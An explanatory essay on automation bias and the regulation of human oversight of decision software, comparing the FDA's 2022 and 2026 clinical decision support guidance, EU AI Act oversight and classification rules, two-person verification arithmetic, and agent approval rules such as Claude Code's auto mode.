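In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets that law in non-binding guidance. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
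- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options, without directing the decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA does not oversee exempt software as a device, so the doctor's review partly takes the place of the agency's.

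The FDA has changed its position on when a recommendation becomes a directive. In its 2022 guidance, it argued that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options, so it treated software with a single specific output as a device. It dropped that argument in January 2026. Such software still fails the third condition for exemption from the device rules, but the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw this policy at any time.

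| What the software gives the doctor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list of treatments | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| One antibiotic, where only one is appropriate | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| A score for the risk of future heart problems | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| A score for the risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
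| An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Device | Device |

These rules do not always get stricter as software moves from informing to recommending to acting. A sepsis alarm, which only informs the doctor, is regulated as a medical device, but software that ranks treatments can be exempt.

### One answer or a list

The evidence for the FDA's earlier preference for lists is mixed. The military command experiment supports it, because wrong recommendations did the most harm there when they named a single best choice. But radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study repeated the software's wrong top answer far more often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone, although the cases differed. The FDA would also regulate any software that analysed the scans itself. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a ranked list protects doctors from automation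 bias, since the list works much like a single recommendation if doctors usually take the first option.

The law firm Sidley (2022) objected that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when the software rates one outcome as by far the most likely. Suppose software recommends the right treatment for 96 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only its recommendation and always follow it make four mistakes. If the software also lists unlikely alternatives, doctors might correct one of those mistakes but switch to a worse treatment for three of the other 96 patients, making six mistakes. With software that is right for only 80 of 100 patients, the same rates of correction and switching would reduce the mistakes from 20 to about 17 or 18. A longer list is therefore more useful when the software is less accurate.

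The FDA's new approach has a different weakness. One of its examples is software that usually lists several possible diagnoses but shows only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software has to estimate how probable they are, and the same error that makes its diagnosis wrong may also make that estimate wrong. If it misses a rare disease, the doctor sees only one diagnosis when a list would have been most useful. The FDA gives examples of acceptable software but no general test for when showing only one option is appropriate.

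### Time and information to review

The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. This distinction is sensible because a rushed check is worth little. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors that followed wrong advice larger.

However, a decision can be rushed without being urgent. Most Polish job-centre clerks lacked the time to consider each case in detail, even though they were not dealing with emergencies. A doctor with 40 patients in a morning may have only seconds to review a recommendation for a routine prescription. The FDA considers whether the intended use is urgent and whether developers expect doctors to have enough time, but the time a particular hospital allows may differ from what developers expect.

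For software to meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In the 2026 version, the agency added that developers should put the most important information first to avoid overloading doctors.

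This information gives doctors a chance to catch errors, but it does not ensure that they will. Many of the people misled in the space capsule experiments had opened all the information they needed to reject the diagnosis, and the officers of the Royal Majesty overlooked the small letters on their GPS screen. A warning about missing data is useful only if doctors see it and understand what it means for their patient.

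The legal condition also concerns what developers intend doctors to be able to do, and it does not require developers to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the condition, but it does not set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch.

### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

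The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026).

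Under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when a system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. The Act singles out advice as a concern, whereas people who favour informing aids usually expect advice to keep users engaged.

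The space capsule experiment supports a warning about advice, since even the aid that only gave information misled many users. But it does not show that advice is more dangerous than action. Drivers also look away from the road more when the car steers, so the special mention of advice is no reason to worry less about systems that act.

Making people aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself. Some participants in the space capsule experiments followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning, and fewer did so once they had seen the aid fail. In a hospital, letting doctors practise on software that makes realistic mistakes would probably help more than displaying a notice about the bias.

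Responsibility for oversight is split between the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it. The supplier can build in safeguards, such as a stop control, make the evidence easier to read, and identify measures for the organisation to put in place. But it cannot give a clerk more time or persuade a supervisor to tolerate overrides, and those conditions appear to have mattered a great deal in the Polish job centres.

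These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement as reasons for changing the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

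The same law weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development. An organisation could meet the new duty without confirming that its staff can recognise a wrong output.

### Requiring two people to agree

The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

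Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of false matches. If they make their mistakes independently, both will accept a false match with probability

**0.4 × 0.4 = 16%**

One reviewer alone would accept 40%. If the second always agrees with the first, the pair will also accept 40%. Requiring the reviewers to verify separately should make copying less likely, but it does not make them fully independent, because both may see the same blurred photograph and both know that the system has proposed a match. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed for a similar reason.

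A second reviewer also rejects some correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them and the two judge independently, the pair will reject 19%. Two-person approval therefore makes most sense when acting on a false match would do much more harm than missing a true one.

### Preparing a decision and approving it

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets some systems avoid the high-risk label even though they operate in a high-risk field. A supplier can declare its system exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions. As the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises them, the system must do one of the following:

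- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- perform a task that prepares for an assessment

For example, software that turns job applications into a table performs a procedural task, as the law firm Freshfields describes such tasks. Recommending which applicant a manager should hire goes well beyond that.

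The exemption for preparatory work is close to the claim that tools that only inform leave people in control. The exemption is reasonable for simple tasks, but preparation can also determine the result. If software summarises each job application and leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the manager may reject the applicant without knowing that anything is missing. A manager with no reason to doubt the summary is unlikely to use their authority to decide differently.

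The European Commission proposes to limit this problem by reading the exemptions narrowly. Under its draft guidelines, as Cuatrecasas describes them, a supplier cannot use an exemption for one part of a larger system if the parts together materially influence a decision about a person. The restriction also covers systems of AI agents. A supplier therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a hiring tool into one program that summarises applications, another that scores the summaries and a third that ranks the scores.

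Under the draft, human involvement also has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk. According to Mondaq, the Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

The evidence supports this order. Whether a person approves each output is a weak indicator of how many errors they catch, so approval is a poor reason to exempt a system from other safeguards. The drawback is that the same duties apply to a tool whether its users check it carefully or follow it blindly.

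The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may still change. According to the draft, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also add or modify conditions in Article 6(3).

### Developers' rules for agents

AI developers set their own rules for when an agent must ask before acting. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so the tool automatically blocks actions that look dangerous instead of asking the user to approve every action.

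This rule separates actions by their consequences, since reading a file and deleting it are both actions but only deleting destroys anything. Like the FDA's rule on urgent decisions, it depends on whether a person has a realistic chance to correct a mistake before it does harm. A stop control like the one the AI Act requires is also most useful when harm builds up slowly, because it can halt an agent halfway through editing 100 files but cannot recall a letter the agent has already sent.

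A company can revise such a rule much faster than a legislature and can measure the effect on its own users. It also benefits commercially if its agent interrupts people less, and no outside body has to approve the change. Anthropic's published tests make its reasoning easier to assess, but they would be more convincing if an independent group repeated them.

### Authority without effective checking

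Rules based on who makes the decision have practical advantages. A regulator can tell from a program's design whether a doctor has to order the treatment, but finding out how many errors doctors catch takes an experiment or an audit. To oversee a program, doctors also need the authority to correct the dose it recommends. And when a doctor makes the decision, a patient who thinks the dose is wrong can ask that doctor to review it.

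The lines are not entirely clear, however. The FDA stopped enforcing its rules on some risk scores in 2026, although the way those scores worked had not changed. Gonzalez and Newberger note that it's unclear how far ahead a score must predict to qualify, since the agency rules out 24 hours without specifying an acceptable period.

A more serious problem is that people can have the authority to overrule a system without effectively checking it. Polish clerks, for example, could reject the computer's category but rarely did so openly. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter said that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

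Gaube and colleagues, citing Ben Green's 2022 work on human oversight, say that people in some settings may be unable to provide the oversight expected of them. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A legal requirement for oversight could then make matters worse. For example, a hospital might buy software it would otherwise consider too unreliable because a doctor has to approve each dose, and then blame the doctor when a wrong dose gets through.

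Regulators could keep their existing categories and also ask for evidence that oversight works. For example, a developer could plant 50 wrong recommendations among several hundred correct ones in a realistic test. If doctors caught 40 of the wrong ones, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The developer would also have to test the doctors under a normal workload and report how many correct recommendations they rejected. The FDA already accepts that developers may sometimes need usability tests, and those tests could measure whether doctors catch mistakes.
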